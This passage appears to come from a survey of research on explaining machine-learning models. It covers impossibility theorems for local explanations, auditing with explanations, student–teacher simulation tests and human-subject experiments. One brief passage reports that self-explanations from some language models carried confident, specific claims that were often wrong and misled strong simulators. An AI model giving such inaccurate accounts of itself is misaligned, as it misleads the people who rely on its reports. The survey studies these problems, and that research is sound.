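|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₀) − ∇*f*(*x*₀)·(*x* − *x*₀)| ≤ (β/2)‖*x* − *x*₀‖²

With β = 2, the gradient lets a learner predict the output to within 0.01 up to a distance of 0.1 from the example. A learner without the gradient, who knows only that the slope never exceeds 1, can do so up to a distance of 0.01. This is a real gain, but with ten features that each range from 0 to 1, the larger region still covers less than a billionth of the possible inputs. An explanation can therefore be informative but hardly improve simulation accuracy. Günther and colleagues describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

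The explainer can also supply the missing assumption by giving a limit on how fast the gradient changes within a stated distance of the example. This makes the gradient informative, but the learner has to trust the limit, because no finite number of examples can confirm it.

SHAP values depend on more of the model than a gradient does, but this does not help the learner. They depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with *x*₀. If the features are continuous, a random input almost never shares an exact value with *x*₀, and a deep tree can behave differently in a thin slice around each value. This problem arises even in models that add up a separate contribution from each feature. In these models, a SHAP value is the feature's contribution at *x*₀ minus its average contribution. But if the learner considers arbitrarily deep trees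 possible, it cannot use the contribution of an income of exactly 30,000 to narrow down the contribution of an income of 30,001.

Limiting the depth changes this, because a tree of depth *K* has at most 2ᴷ leaves. Fitting some samples requires all of them, so the tree can't also be adjusted to match the given SHAP values. The proof shows that the values rule something out, but it doesn't show that a learner could work out what that is.

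A counterfactual gives the learner only a second labelled example unless it is guaranteed to be the closest one to *x*₀. With that guarantee, the learner also knows that every input nearer to *x*₀ gets the same output as *x*₀. Programs that generate counterfactuals usually rely on heuristic search and cannot give this guarantee.

Günther and colleagues also prove that any finite number of explanations of the uninformative kinds remains uninformative for the same classes, because a function can satisfy all of them by changing in a separate tiny region for each one. The theorem does not cover overlapping anchors, which can be informative together. Suppose a bank approves 75% of the people who satisfy some rule. A stricter rule picks out half of these people, and the bank approves 50% of that half. All the refusals must then be in the stricter group, so the bank approves everyone else who satisfies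 the first rule.

### Certainty and probability

The definition only counts what a learner can rule out with certainty, but a learner can predict well without certainty. Suppose a learner is told in an anchor that the bank approves 97% of people who earn over 40,000 and have no missed payments. If the learner predicts approval for all such people, it will be right 97% of the time, as long as the test inputs come from the same population. This is a large simulation gain if the learner previously had to guess. But under the definition, the anchor is uninformative when the model can be a tree of any depth, because for any finite sample, some tree refuses everyone in the sample who satisfies the rule, apart from *x*₀, and still approves 97% of such people overall.

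But that tree has to be chosen after the sample is known. If the model is already fixed, the chance that ten random people who satisfy the rule all belong to the refused 3% is less than one in a million billion. Günther and colleagues acknowledge this gap and would like to extend their framework, in future research, to learners who rule out functions with high probability.

The objection is strongest for anchors, because an anchor's precision is itself a probability for new inputs. A gradient has no such number, so to use one, a learner must already believe that smooth functions are more likely than functions with a ripple exactly where someone asked for an explanation. That belief may well be reasonable for a particular kind of model, but the learner can't get it from the gradient. The theorems are therefore best read as a list of what a learner needs to know besides the explanation. They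 do not show that local explanations fail in practice, which would have to be tested in experiments on trained models.

### Attributions and nearby changes

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) provide both a theorem and such experiments in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They study attribution methods with two properties. The attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over a set of baseline inputs, and if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to *x*₀.

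The sign of a feature's attribution does not always show whether increasing the feature would increase the output, although users often read a positive attribution that way. In a model with one feature, the attribution is the output at *x*₀ minus the average output. If a credit score rises with income around *x*₀ but is below its average there, income gets a negative attribution even though earning a little more would raise the score.

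Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any attribution and any nearby behaviour, provided the class contains enough simple functions made of linear pieces. Someone who uses attributions to tell two kinds of behaviour apart, such as rising and falling outputs, therefore does no better than a coin toss in the worst case. The failure also occurs in models that were not built to produce it. For the functions *f*(*x*) = *ax*² − *x*, with *a* drawn from a standard normal distribution and baseline inputs of 0.87 and −0.87, the attribution at *x* = 1 has the wrong sign about 31% of the time.

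Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten small networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions revealed how the output responded when a feature moved by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but all methods were close to guessing on images. This weakens the hope that ordinary training makes models simple enough for attributions to work. However, the experiments tested only small changes, and SHAP values might be more useful for comparing an applicant with the average.

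A learner can use a gradient to predict the effect of small enough changes to the input, but how small depends on the model. A learner who knows nothing about the model's smoothness cannot tell how large a change the gradient can accurately predict, so a gradient can be correct and still uninformative by Günther's definition.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that feature-by-feature attributions can fail on much simpler functions that have only one group of correlated features. It proposes attributing the output to groups of features instead.

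For questions about nearby changes, it can be better to query the model directly. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature does, and we want to know whether moving one feature by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. If it can, the output must differ from its starting value on at least a fifth of that range, so 11 random queries will detect the change with a probability of at least 91%. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries are enough for ten features that move together. These queries work because we know a limit on how fast the output can change, but the theorem still applies to SHAP and Integrated Gradients even when we know that limit.

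### Auditing with explanations

An auditor often needs to know only one thing about a model, such as whether it uses an applicant's sex. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) calculate how many queries finding this out takes if every answer comes with an explanation.

The closest counterfactual works best, because a single query is enough to show whether a linear classifier uses sex. The classifier's boundary is flat, so the shortest path from an applicant to the boundary meets it at a right angle. The applicant and the counterfactual therefore differ in sex exactly when the model uses sex. From the same query, a learner can also predict every other decision, since one point on a flat boundary and the direction at right angles to it determine the whole boundary.

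An anchor can be true without teaching the learner anything new. If the learner already knows that a bank approves everyone above some credit score, then an approval at 700 is enough for it to infer that everyone from 700 to 850 is approved, and an anchor stating this adds nothing. But in experiments with more typical anchors, Yadav and colleagues learned a linear model of people's incomes equally well with less than half the queries they needed without anchors.

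For decision trees, the explanation was the path that an applicant takes through the tree. In the worst case, the auditor needs about as many queries as the tree has nodes, but the average was far lower. For a tree with 1,030 nodes that predicted credit defaults, an auditor who saw the paths needed 54 queries on average to discover that the tree used sex. Testing random pairs of applicants who differed only in sex took 905.

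All these reductions in queries assume that the company tells the truth. If it answers every query with a model other than the one being audited, the auditor cannot detect this from the answers. If only the explanations might be false, checking them can take more queries than they save. By the formulas in *XAudit*, confirming an anchor's precision to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 18,400 samples. An auditor who ignores explanations can detect a feature that affects 1% of decisions by testing about 300 pairs.

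In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider a less powerful auditor, who cannot choose inputs and sees only a random collection of decisions with their explanations, as rejected job applicants might if they pooled their letters. Each explanation consists of a region around one input and a simple rule that supposedly matches the model there. To check the rule, the auditor needs decisions about other people in the same region. If the smallest region contains a share λ of the population, the number of decisions needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ.

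An explanation's region can be extremely small when there are many features. In one example, the inputs lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different output from the other two. For an input on the outer sphere, any linear explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−*d*) of the population, where *d* is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than a billionth of the population.

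Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that local explanations are true, and that only an auditor with more access to the model can. The auditor may not need to see the model's weights. If the auditor can submit realistic inputs from inside a region and rely on the answers, the number of queries needed to check the explanation for that region does not depend on how few people fall within it.

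## Trained networks as learners

The theorems on local explanations show which explanations could help a learner in principle, but experiments are needed to measure how much a particular learner gains from them. Trained networks are convenient subjects for these experiments because a tester can give explanations to one network, withhold them from an otherwise identical one, and train both on thousands of examples.

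### The student–teacher protocol

Pruthi and colleagues devised a procedure that several later studies follow:

1. The tester runs the target model on a set of inputs and records its outputs.
2. An explanation method marks the words in each input that mattered most to the output. Every method marks the same share of the words, so none can gain by sending more.
3. One student network learns to reproduce the outputs from the inputs alone. A second student of the same design also receives the marks during training.
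4. Both students predict the target model's outputs on new inputs, without marks, and the tester calculates the simulation gain.

A network has no built-in way to read a mark, so the tester has to supply one. Pruthi and colleagues tried two. The first acts on the student's attention, the weights with which language models such as BERT set how much each word contributes. It adds a penalty to the student's loss:

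loss = prediction error + λ · KL(α_marks ‖ α_student)

Here α_marks is an attention distribution spread evenly over the marked words, with almost none on the rest, and α_student is the student's attention. The KL divergence grows as the two differ more, so the penalty pushes the student to attend to the marked words. In the second method, the student predicts both the marks and the output, using mostly the same weights for both tasks. If the tasks have something in common, training on one helps with the other.

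### Results on film reviews

In the main experiment, from 2020, the target model was a BERT network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 93.5% accuracy. Pruthi and colleagues compared seven explanation methods, each marking 10% of the words.

The most helpful method marked the words that the target model attended to most. With these marks, a BERT student trained on 1,000 reviews reached a simulation accuracy of 93.9%, slightly above the 93.6% it reached with 4,000 unmarked reviews. Integrated Gradients came second with a gain of about one point, and LIME brought no gain when this student learned through its own attention. LIME nevertheless came first on two common tests that delete words and measure how the target model's output changes.

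These accuracies partly reflect how well the student judges the reviews. The target model was wrong on about 6.5% of them, so a student that was always right would match it 93.5% of the time without having learned anything about its mistakes. A student could therefore score 92% without reproducing any of those mistakes. With 2,000 marked reviews, the same BERT student reached 95.2%. It differed from the target model on only 4.8% of reviews, so it must have reproduced at least a quarter of the model's mistakes.

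Attention marks have an obvious advantage with a student that learns by adjusting its attention. Pruthi and colleagues reply that the marks also helped a BiLSTM, an older kind of network without an attention mechanism, which learned by predicting them. With 4,000 reviews, the marks raised its accuracy from 71.1% to 78.1%. But marks on random words raised it to 75.8%, and a deliberately useless scheme, which marked the opening words of positive reviews and the next few words of negative ones, raised it to 77.4%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from learning a second task, regardless of which words are marked. Random marks are a fairer baseline for this student than no marks, and attention marks beat them by only 2.3 points.

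The useless scheme checked for leakage, because it would get a perfect score if students still had the marks during the test. It barely helped most of the other students and made some less accurate. With 1,000 reviews, it lowered one BERT student's accuracy from 91.5% to 82.8%.

In a second task, the target model answered questions about passages and marked the phrases that linked each question to its passage. These marks raised the student's score by 7.9 points when it learned from 250 examples, by 2.9 points with 4,000 and not at all with 16,000. The student needed fewer examples when it had the marks, but it could learn just as much without them if it had enough examples.

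Pruthi and colleagues also tried the protocol on 30 crowdworkers, who studied 40 reviews with marks and then predicted the target model's output on 20 unmarked reviews. Average accuracy was 69% with attention marks, 68% with LIME and 75% with random marks. Individual scores varied so much that none of these differences was statistically significant. The crowdworker results therefore neither confirm nor refute the ranking from the networks.

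### Explainers that learn to teach

If a student's accuracy measures how good an explanation is, a program can also use it to improve the explanation. Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, did this with two nested optimisations. Let θ be the student's weights and φ the adjustable settings of the explainer:

θ\*(φ) = the θ that minimises [prediction error + β · mismatch with the explanations]

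φ\* = the φ that minimises [prediction error of student θ\*(φ) on other inputs, without explanations]

The inner optimisation trains a student on the current explanations. The outer optimisation changes the explainer so that the resulting student better predicts the target model, which stays fixed.

Solving this exactly would mean training a new student after every small change to φ. Fernandes and colleagues instead let the student take one training step and then a trial step that they discard. They differentiate through the trial step to calculate how a small change in φ would have affected the student's error. They then adjust φ accordingly and repeat, without restarting the student.

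A transformer has many attention mechanisms, called heads. In the explainer, φ determines how much each head counts towards the final marks. The network for film reviews had 48 heads, and most ended up with a weight of zero.

| Task and number of examples | No explanation | Best fixed method | Learned explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 500 | 81.7% | 84.8% | 91.5% |
| Film reviews, 2,000 | 84.8% | 91.5% | 92.8% |
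| Photographs, 2,250 | 81.2% | 82.5% | 83.1% |
| Photographs, 9,000 | 85.2% | 85.9% | 86.0% |
| Quality of translations, 2,100 | 0.746 | 0.812 | 0.816 |
| Quality of translations, 8,400 | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.856 |

The last two rows give the correlation between the student's scores and the target model's. The learned explainer did much better than the best fixed method only on film reviews, where the student learned as much from 500 examples with the learned explanations as from 2,000 with the best fixed method. On the other tasks, it did about as well as the best fixed method, which a tester would otherwise have to find by trial and error.

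Fernandes and colleagues then compared the explanations with words that people had marked as reasons for a review's verdict, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The learned explainer scored 0.73, compared with 0.68 for a plain average of all attention heads. The best single head scored 0.75, but finding it required the human marks, which the learned explainer never saw. For translations, the learned explainer did about as well as a simple gradient method. For photographs, three volunteers ranked its heat maps closest to how they would explain the decision themselves.

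This agreement is some evidence that the explainer and student had not developed a private code, although an explainer that can only reweight existing heads could hardly develop one. The agreement doesn't show that the explanations would teach people, because the volunteers judged how natural the explanations looked and did not predict anything. The explainer was also trained together with the student used to test it, so a different kind of student might gain less from its explanations.

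Similarly, *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes rewarding language models for explanations of themselves that help an outside simulator predict them. In its example, a model's explanation is that it refuses every request containing the word "bomb" and no others. This would be a poor policy, but the explanation, if true, would be very useful for predicting the model. However, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

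### Two students, two rankings

The gain from an explanation depends on the learner, so the same explanations can rank in opposite orders for two students. Suppose two students apply any statement about the loan model literally, but without other information one predicts refusal and the other predicts approval.

| Explanation | Accuracy if the default is refusal | Accuracy if the default is approval |
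|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| A: the bank refuses everyone without a steady income | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| B: the bank approves everyone with a steady income, no missed payments, low debt and a savings account | 93.8% | 12.5% |

Both statements are true. The first student already predicted every refusal in A, so it learns only from B. The second already predicted every approval in B, so it learns only from A.

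Such reversals also happen with trained networks. The first four rows of this table come from Pruthi and colleagues and the last two from Fernandes and colleagues. All six rows are for film reviews.

| Student | No explanation | One method | Another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Different network:* BERT-base | 93.6% | gradient × input: 94.4% | DeepLIFT: 92.0% |
| BERT-large | 93.7% | gradient × input: 93.5% | DeepLIFT: 94.8% |
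| *Different use of marks:* adjusts its attention | 92.6% | layer conductance: 93.6% | gradient size: 92.8% |
| Predicts the marks | 92.6% | layer conductance: 92.2% | gradient size: 93.1% |
| *Different number of reviews:* 500 | 81.7% | attention in all layers: 83.0% | attention in last layer: 80.9% |
| 2,000 | 84.8% | attention in all layers: 90.1% | attention in last layer: 91.5% |

Some of the gaps in the first four rows are small enough to be due to chance. The last reversal probably isn't, because Fernandes and colleagues trained five students for each result and the interquartile ranges of the students' scores do not overlap.

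Pruthi and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, to measure the overall agreement between students' rankings of the methods. Across all pairings of networks and ways of using the marks, τ averaged 0.52, which means that two students put roughly three out of four pairs of methods in the same order. They report a much higher average of 0.95 for students that differed only in settings such as size and learning rate, but the published ranks for the four settings in their table give an average of about 0.66.

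The form in which students receive an explanation also matters. Integrated Gradients ranked second with Pruthi and colleagues' BERT-base student, but it lowered accuracy when Fernandes and colleagues trained students on 1,000 or 2,000 film reviews. Fernandes and colleagues suspect the results differed because they gave their students a score for every word instead of marking only the top 10%.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compares trained students with a language model that reads an explanation and predicts the target model's answer directly. The target models answered questions about a passage. The student was a smaller language model, trained in two versions. One learned to imitate only the target models' answers, and the other learned to imitate their explanations as well. Both versions wrote out reasoning during the test.

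Step-by-step reasoning helped under both protocols. It increased the share of answers that the student predicted correctly word for word by 15.3 points for a Llama target and 3.3 points for a Mistral target. Reasons that the target models gave after answering added 0.5 points for Llama and 4.3 for Mistral. Explanations that quote the most influential sentence of the passage changed the student's score by at most one point but raised the language-model judge's score by 10 to 17 points.

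The likely cause is that the judge's prompts, as printed in the study, do not include the passage. A quoted sentence therefore gives the judge new text, while the student already has the whole passage. The study measures agreement between the protocols with rank correlations, which are highest for step-by-step reasoning and weak or negative for quoted text. Each correlation is based on only six numbers, from three target models scored in two ways, so the gains themselves are better evidence.

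### Averaging over students or choosing one

Pruthi and colleagues recommend averaging the gain over varied student networks, training-set sizes and ways of using explanations. This reduces the influence of any one student's quirks, but the average still depends on which students the tester includes. In the loan example, explanation A has an average gain of 25 points and explanation B about 3, yet A teaches nothing to a student that expects refusals. Reporting each student's gain alongside the average would reveal such differences.

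Another approach is to use the network most capable of imitating the target model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives its students the same architecture as the target model and trains a separate student for each explanation method. Such a student can represent the target model's function, but it may be a poor stand-in for a person. The scheme that marked opening words is a counterexample to the study's argument that highlighted words cannot leak the answer because they come from the input and so add no information.

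Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, train a network on the same task and information that people would get in a planned study. They use the network's accuracy to decide which explanations are worth testing on people. The network gets the explanations during the test if people would.

In one task, the learner had to say whether increasing one feature would increase the target model's output.

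| Explanation | Network, 100 training examples | People, 15 practice examples |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.2% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 57.3% | 41.4% |
| None | 57.9% | 48.6% |

The network's results correctly showed that only one of the two methods, LIME, was helpful, but they greatly overestimated how well people would do. Chen and colleagues therefore advise testers to rely only on large differences between explanations and not to treat the network's accuracy as a prediction of how accurate people will be.

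Even when a learner gets the same information as people, the choice of learner can change the result. When Chen and colleagues replaced the network with a set of decision trees, the trees needed more than 16 examples to benefit from LIME. With 16, they scored 48%, no better than guessing, while the network scored 94.5%. A tester who gave the trees about as many examples as people had would have rejected LIME, the only explanation that helped people.

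In another task, the network had to predict the target model's output. After 32 examples, it reached 99.8% accuracy with LIME explanations and 83.7% without explanations. But this version of LIME also included the output of its own approximate model, which nearly gives away the answer. With only the feature weights, the network reached 90.8%.

### What the material lacks and what training misses

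A trained student can fail to predict the model because of a fault in the material, which may fit several functions that differ on new inputs. The student can also fail with sufficient material if the training procedure doesn't find a function that fits it.

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measured how often a student agrees with its target model separately from how accurate the student is. In distillation, the student learns from the probabilities that the target model gives to every possible answer, which contain more information than the final answer alone. In an easy case with small networks and handwritten digits, the student matched the target model on over 99% of new images. With larger networks and photographs in 100 categories, agreement stayed below 80%, even though the student had the same design as the target model and could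 in principle have copied it perfectly.

More training material helped only a little. The extra examples made the right function easier to identify but also harder to fit. When the target was made up of five networks, agreement was 84.5% with ordinary variation of the training images and 86% with the best of the many other methods tried. The students often failed to match the target even on the images they had trained on. In one experiment with heavily altered images, agreement on the training material fell to 60%.

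Longer training did not solve the problem. For a smaller network, agreement on the training images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started students from a mixture of random weights and the target model's final weights. Students reached nearly 100% agreement when the target's share was 37.5%, but ended at a poor solution when it was 25% or less. The material and the student's design were the same in both cases, so the students failed because training did not find the right weights.

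Students agreed with the target model on about 77% of new images, whether or not they started from the weights it had before its own training. In subliminal learning, by contrast, the spread of traits depended on shared starting weights. Stanton and colleagues also found that students of a completely different target model often agreed with the original one nearly as much as its own students did. Much of the agreement therefore came from both networks being right about the images.

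The same ambiguity affects tests of explanations. A gain of zero may mean that the marks contained nothing useful, or that the student could not learn from them. This is one reason to be cautious about applying the protocol to harder outputs, such as the whole translated sentences in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026). A positive gain may mean that the marks rule out functions that fit the examples, which could help any learner, or that they only steer the training procedure away from a poor solution, which would not help a person who does not learn that way.

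A tester can begin to separate these cases by reporting how well each student matches the target model on the training inputs as well as on new ones. If both students match it on the training inputs but only the student with explanations does well on new ones, the explanations probably helped that student choose among functions that fit the training data. If the student without explanations cannot reproduce the training outputs, the gain may come from the explanations making training easier. Adding a student that receives random marks instead of explanations would show how much of the gain depends on what the explanations contain.

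## People as learners

In Chen and colleagues' comparison, a trained network gained far more from LIME than people did. Measuring how much people gain from an explanation therefore requires experiments on people, which cost more and give noisier results than experiments on networks. The main ones date from 2018 to 2022, and most of their target models are outdated classifiers. These experiments are still useful evidence about how people learn, which changes more slowly than models do.

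### Five kinds of explanation

Hase and Bansal worked with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some predicted how a network would judge film reviews, and others predicted whether a network would estimate a person's income at over $50,000. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the network's output for an edited version of an input, first without an explanation of its output for the original input and then with one. Hase and Bansal balanced the test inputs so that students could not succeed by giving the true answer instead of predicting the network's output.

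Without explanations, students averaged 62.7% on reviews and 70.7% on incomes. The table shows how many points each kind of explanation added, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Incomes |
|---|---|---|
| LIME: weights for the most important features | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor: a rule that nearly guarantees the output | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Prototype: the most similar stored example | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
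| Decision boundary: a series of edits that changes the output | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| All four combined | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only LIME's effect on incomes is clearly above zero. Grouping the results by type of test instead gives one more clear gain, of 9.5 ± 8.6 points for prototypes in the counterfactual test. But the two groupings involve 20 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, one of them would look significant on average even if no explanation helped, so both gains are modest evidence. The intervals are also wide, so the study may have missed real benefits. Halving the intervals would have taken about four times as many students.

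Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between rounds to the explanations, but students in the forward test had also seen the examples a second time and had already thought about the test inputs once. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) criticises the fixed order of the rounds and avoids the problem by putting each participant in only one condition.

A true explanation can fail to help students predict the network's output, as one of the edited reviews shows. The network judged a review of "a bittersweet film" positive, and the anchor explanation was that the word "bittersweet" made a positive output very likely. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the network judged it negative. The anchor did not apply to a review without "bittersweet", so it gave students no reason to predict either output.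 After seeing explanations of various kinds, students got this item right in only 7 of 13 responses.

### When heat maps help

Colin and colleagues studied heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier's output. They recruited 1,150 crowdworkers for three tasks and kept about 240 per task after screening, or 30 per condition. Each participant studied five images with the classifier's outputs, predicted its outputs for seven new images without heat maps, and repeated this twice with other images. One group saw no heat maps, and another saw maps of whatever was visually striking in the image, made without using the classifier.

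In the first task, the classifier had to distinguish huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow. The second used leaves from two plant families that differ in details such as their veins. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which the classifier often confused. The table gives the average simulation gain over the three rounds, in points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group without heat maps.

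| Heat map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Unrelated to the classifier | −3.0 | +1.6 | −3.8 |
| Grad-CAM | +20.9* | +7.4 | −6.3 |
| Occlusion | +13.3* | +7.4 | −4.5 |
| SmoothGrad | +12.4* | +9.8* | −4.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | +9.5 | +8.3* | −1.3 |
| Plain gradient | +4.0 | +9.6* | +0.1 |
| Gradient × input | +4.1 | +4.5 | −3.2 |

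The best method depends on the task. Plain gradients were among the least useful methods for huskies but among the most useful for leaves, and no method helped with foxes.

Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows where to look but not what to look for. A highlighted ear, for example, does not show whether its shape, size or colour matters, whereas a highlighted patch of snow is enough to show that the classifier relies on snow. They support this with their finding that heat maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three pairs of classes, which also differ in other ways. In the fox task, people without heat maps made no lasting progress over the three rounds, so 15 images may have been too few to convey the classifier's rule.

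The results also cast doubt on a common shortcut, which is to rate heat maps by deleting the highlighted pixels and measuring how much the classifier's output changes. The methods that did best on this test of faithfulness tended to be among the least useful to people. Simplicity, which Colin and colleagues estimated from the heat map's compressed file size, predicted usefulness better in the husky task. The simplest maps helped most there, as one would expect if people learn short descriptions more easily, but there was no clear pattern in the other two tasks.

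### Information per second

Accuracy takes no account of how long people need. Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, combined accuracy and speed in an information transfer rate:

ITR = I(person's answers; model's outputs) / average time per answer

The numerator is mutual information, the number of bits by which a person's answer reduces uncertainty about the model's output. Fast guessing therefore scores zero. If the model gives two outputs equally often and people make both kinds of error equally often, an agreement rate of *p* is worth

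1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits

In the experiment, crowdworkers sorted book descriptions into nine categories and film reviews into two. Some saw plain text, and others saw text with three words highlighted by either LIME or COVAR, a simpler method that favours words whose presence varies with the model's output across many texts.

| Task | No highlights | LIME | COVAR |
|---|---|---|---|
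| Books | 0.156 bits/s | 0.179 bits/s | 0.189 bits/s |
| Film reviews | 0.020 bits/s | 0.045 bits/s | 0.072 bits/s |

With COVAR, the rate for film reviews is 3.6 times as high as without highlights. The underlying changes are smaller. By the formula above, agreement with the model rose from roughly 74% to 88%, while the average time per review fell from 8.9 to 6.7 seconds. The rate grows so much because an answer only slightly better than chance carries very little information. In a separate check on books, highlighting random words lowered the rate by 4.5%.

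The experiment did not test whether people had learned anything about the model. The highlights appeared in the same texts that people had to sort, so a highlighted word such as "hilarious" could reveal the model's output. The workers were also trying to give the true category and did not know that a model existed. A better test would withhold the highlights and count the time people spent studying explanations as well as the time they took to answer.

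Schmidt and Biessmann also proposed measuring trust by dividing this rate by the same rate computed with the true labels. The ratio exceeded 1 for film reviews with COVAR, which they interpreted as too much trust in the model. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) objects that the ratio measures agreement, not reliance. The objection is especially strong here because the participants had never heard of the model and so could not rely on it.

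### Choosing examples with a model of the learner

Bayesian teaching, a one-step version of the pedagogical sampling equations, selects explanations by their effect on a simulated learner. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, applied it to an image classifier. In one of their cases, the classifier mistakes a picture of a barn for a flagpole, and the explanation consists of two pictures of barns and two of flagpoles. A program selects them as follows:

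1. It draws 1,000 random pairs of barn pictures and 1,000 random pairs of flagpole pictures from the training data. Combining them gives a million possible sets of four.
2. For each set, a simulated learner compares the target picture *d* with both pairs. Let *f*(*d* | pair) be the probability density it assigns to *d* if *d* belongs to the same category as the pair. The learner's belief that the answer is "flagpole" is then

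   *f*(*d* | flagpole pair) / [*f*(*d* | flagpole pair) + *f*(*d* | barn pair)]

3. The program chooses a set that gives the simulated learner a strong belief in the classifier's actual output. If the densities are 0.45 for the flagpole pair and 0.05 for the barn pair, the belief is 0.9. Yang and colleagues called a set helpful if the belief was above 0.8.

The simulated learner uses the same internal features as the classifier, but it has only four examples to learn from, while the classifier learned from about 100,000. A person may see different similarities between examples, and so find different examples helpful.

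The same principle yields RISE heat maps if the program selects pixels instead of pictures.

### People expect the classifier to agree with them

Yang and colleagues tested these explanations on 631 crowdworkers, divided among 15 conditions. Each person saw 150 images and predicted which of two categories the classifier had assigned to each one. The classifier was right on 50 images and wrong on 100. Participants were told that it sometimes made mistakes, but they received no feedback. The table compares 76 people who saw no explanations with 66 who saw helpful examples and heat maps.

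| | No explanation | Examples and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the classifier was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Accuracy when the classifier was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Overall accuracy (95% interval) | 49.8% (48.8–50.8) | 55.0% (52.6–57.5) |

The first column fits what Yang and colleagues call belief projection, in which people predict that the classifier will give the answer they would give themselves. Someone who recognised every image and always projected would score 100% when the classifier was right, 0% when it was wrong and 33% overall. People also predicted the classifier's correct answers better and its mistakes worse when they knew the two categories well, which is further evidence of projection.

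Explanations reduced belief projection, mostly by making people more doubtful in general. Without explanations, people chose the true category for 85% of the images that the classifier got right and 67% of those it got wrong, a gap of 18 points. With explanations, they chose it for 79% and 56%, a gap of 23 points. Only the five-point increase in the gap shows that people got better at telling the classifier's mistakes from its correct answers.

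The overall gain of 5.2 points therefore depends on the classifier being wrong on two thirds of the test images. If it had been right on 90% of them, and people had kept the same accuracy on the images it got right and on those it got wrong, explanations would have lowered overall accuracy from 80.0% to 75.4%. Explanations would stop helping once the classifier was right about 64% of the time.

Heat maps and examples had different effects. Heat maps helped people predict the model's mistakes but made them worse at predicting its correct answers. Heat maps also weakened the influence of familiarity. For example, people who can easily recognise a barn may notice that the heat map highlights the weathervane more than the building, and so suspect a mistake.

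Helpful examples made people better at predicting the classifier's correct answers than a mixed selection of examples did, but had no clear effect on how well they predicted its mistakes. To convey that the classifier mistakes a barn for a flagpole, the examples have to make the barn look like a flagpole, which probably doesn't work on people who already know what a barn is. Examples were most useful for unfamiliar categories that the classifier got right, such as two similar breeds of terrier.

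The mixed selection was a weak comparison, though. Yang and colleagues call these examples "random", but they chose them to range evenly from very misleading to very helpful. About half of the sets should have led the simulated learner to the wrong answer, so the helpful examples may have looked better partly because the misleading ones did harm. When the researchers pooled both kinds and compared them with no examples, they found no significant difference.

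The examples could also leak the classifier's answer, because the program chose them to suit each test image and that answer, and people saw them next to the image. People could often be right by picking the category whose examples looked more like the image, without learning anything that would help with the next one. The experiment therefore measures how well people can interpret an explanation of one output, not how well the explanation prepares them for new inputs.

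### Radiologists and an AI diagnosis

*Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a later study of Bayesian teaching with seven radiology residents and one medical student. They predicted whether an AI system had found a pneumothorax, a leak of air around the lung, in each of eight chest X-rays. Before each prediction, they made their own diagnosis, then studied four other X-rays chosen by Bayesian teaching and saw a heat map of the X-ray in question. In the four examples, the AI had correctly found a pneumothorax, incorrectly found one, correctly found none, and incorrectly found none.

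The doctors predicted 6 of the 8 outputs correctly on average, with scores ranging from 5 to 7. The AI was wrong on four of the X-rays, so a doctor who always gave the true diagnosis would have scored 4. The participants' predictions still tracked the AI's output after Folke and colleagues adjusted for the doctors' own diagnoses.

Nobody in the study made predictions without explanations, so the simulation gain cannot be calculated. Most of the doctors' success may be due to the heat maps, which showed the AI's estimated probability that each pixel belonged to a pneumothorax. The AI based its diagnosis on these same estimates, so a doctor could predict a positive diagnosis just by seeing a large bright area. The study provides little evidence that the chosen examples taught the doctors anything.

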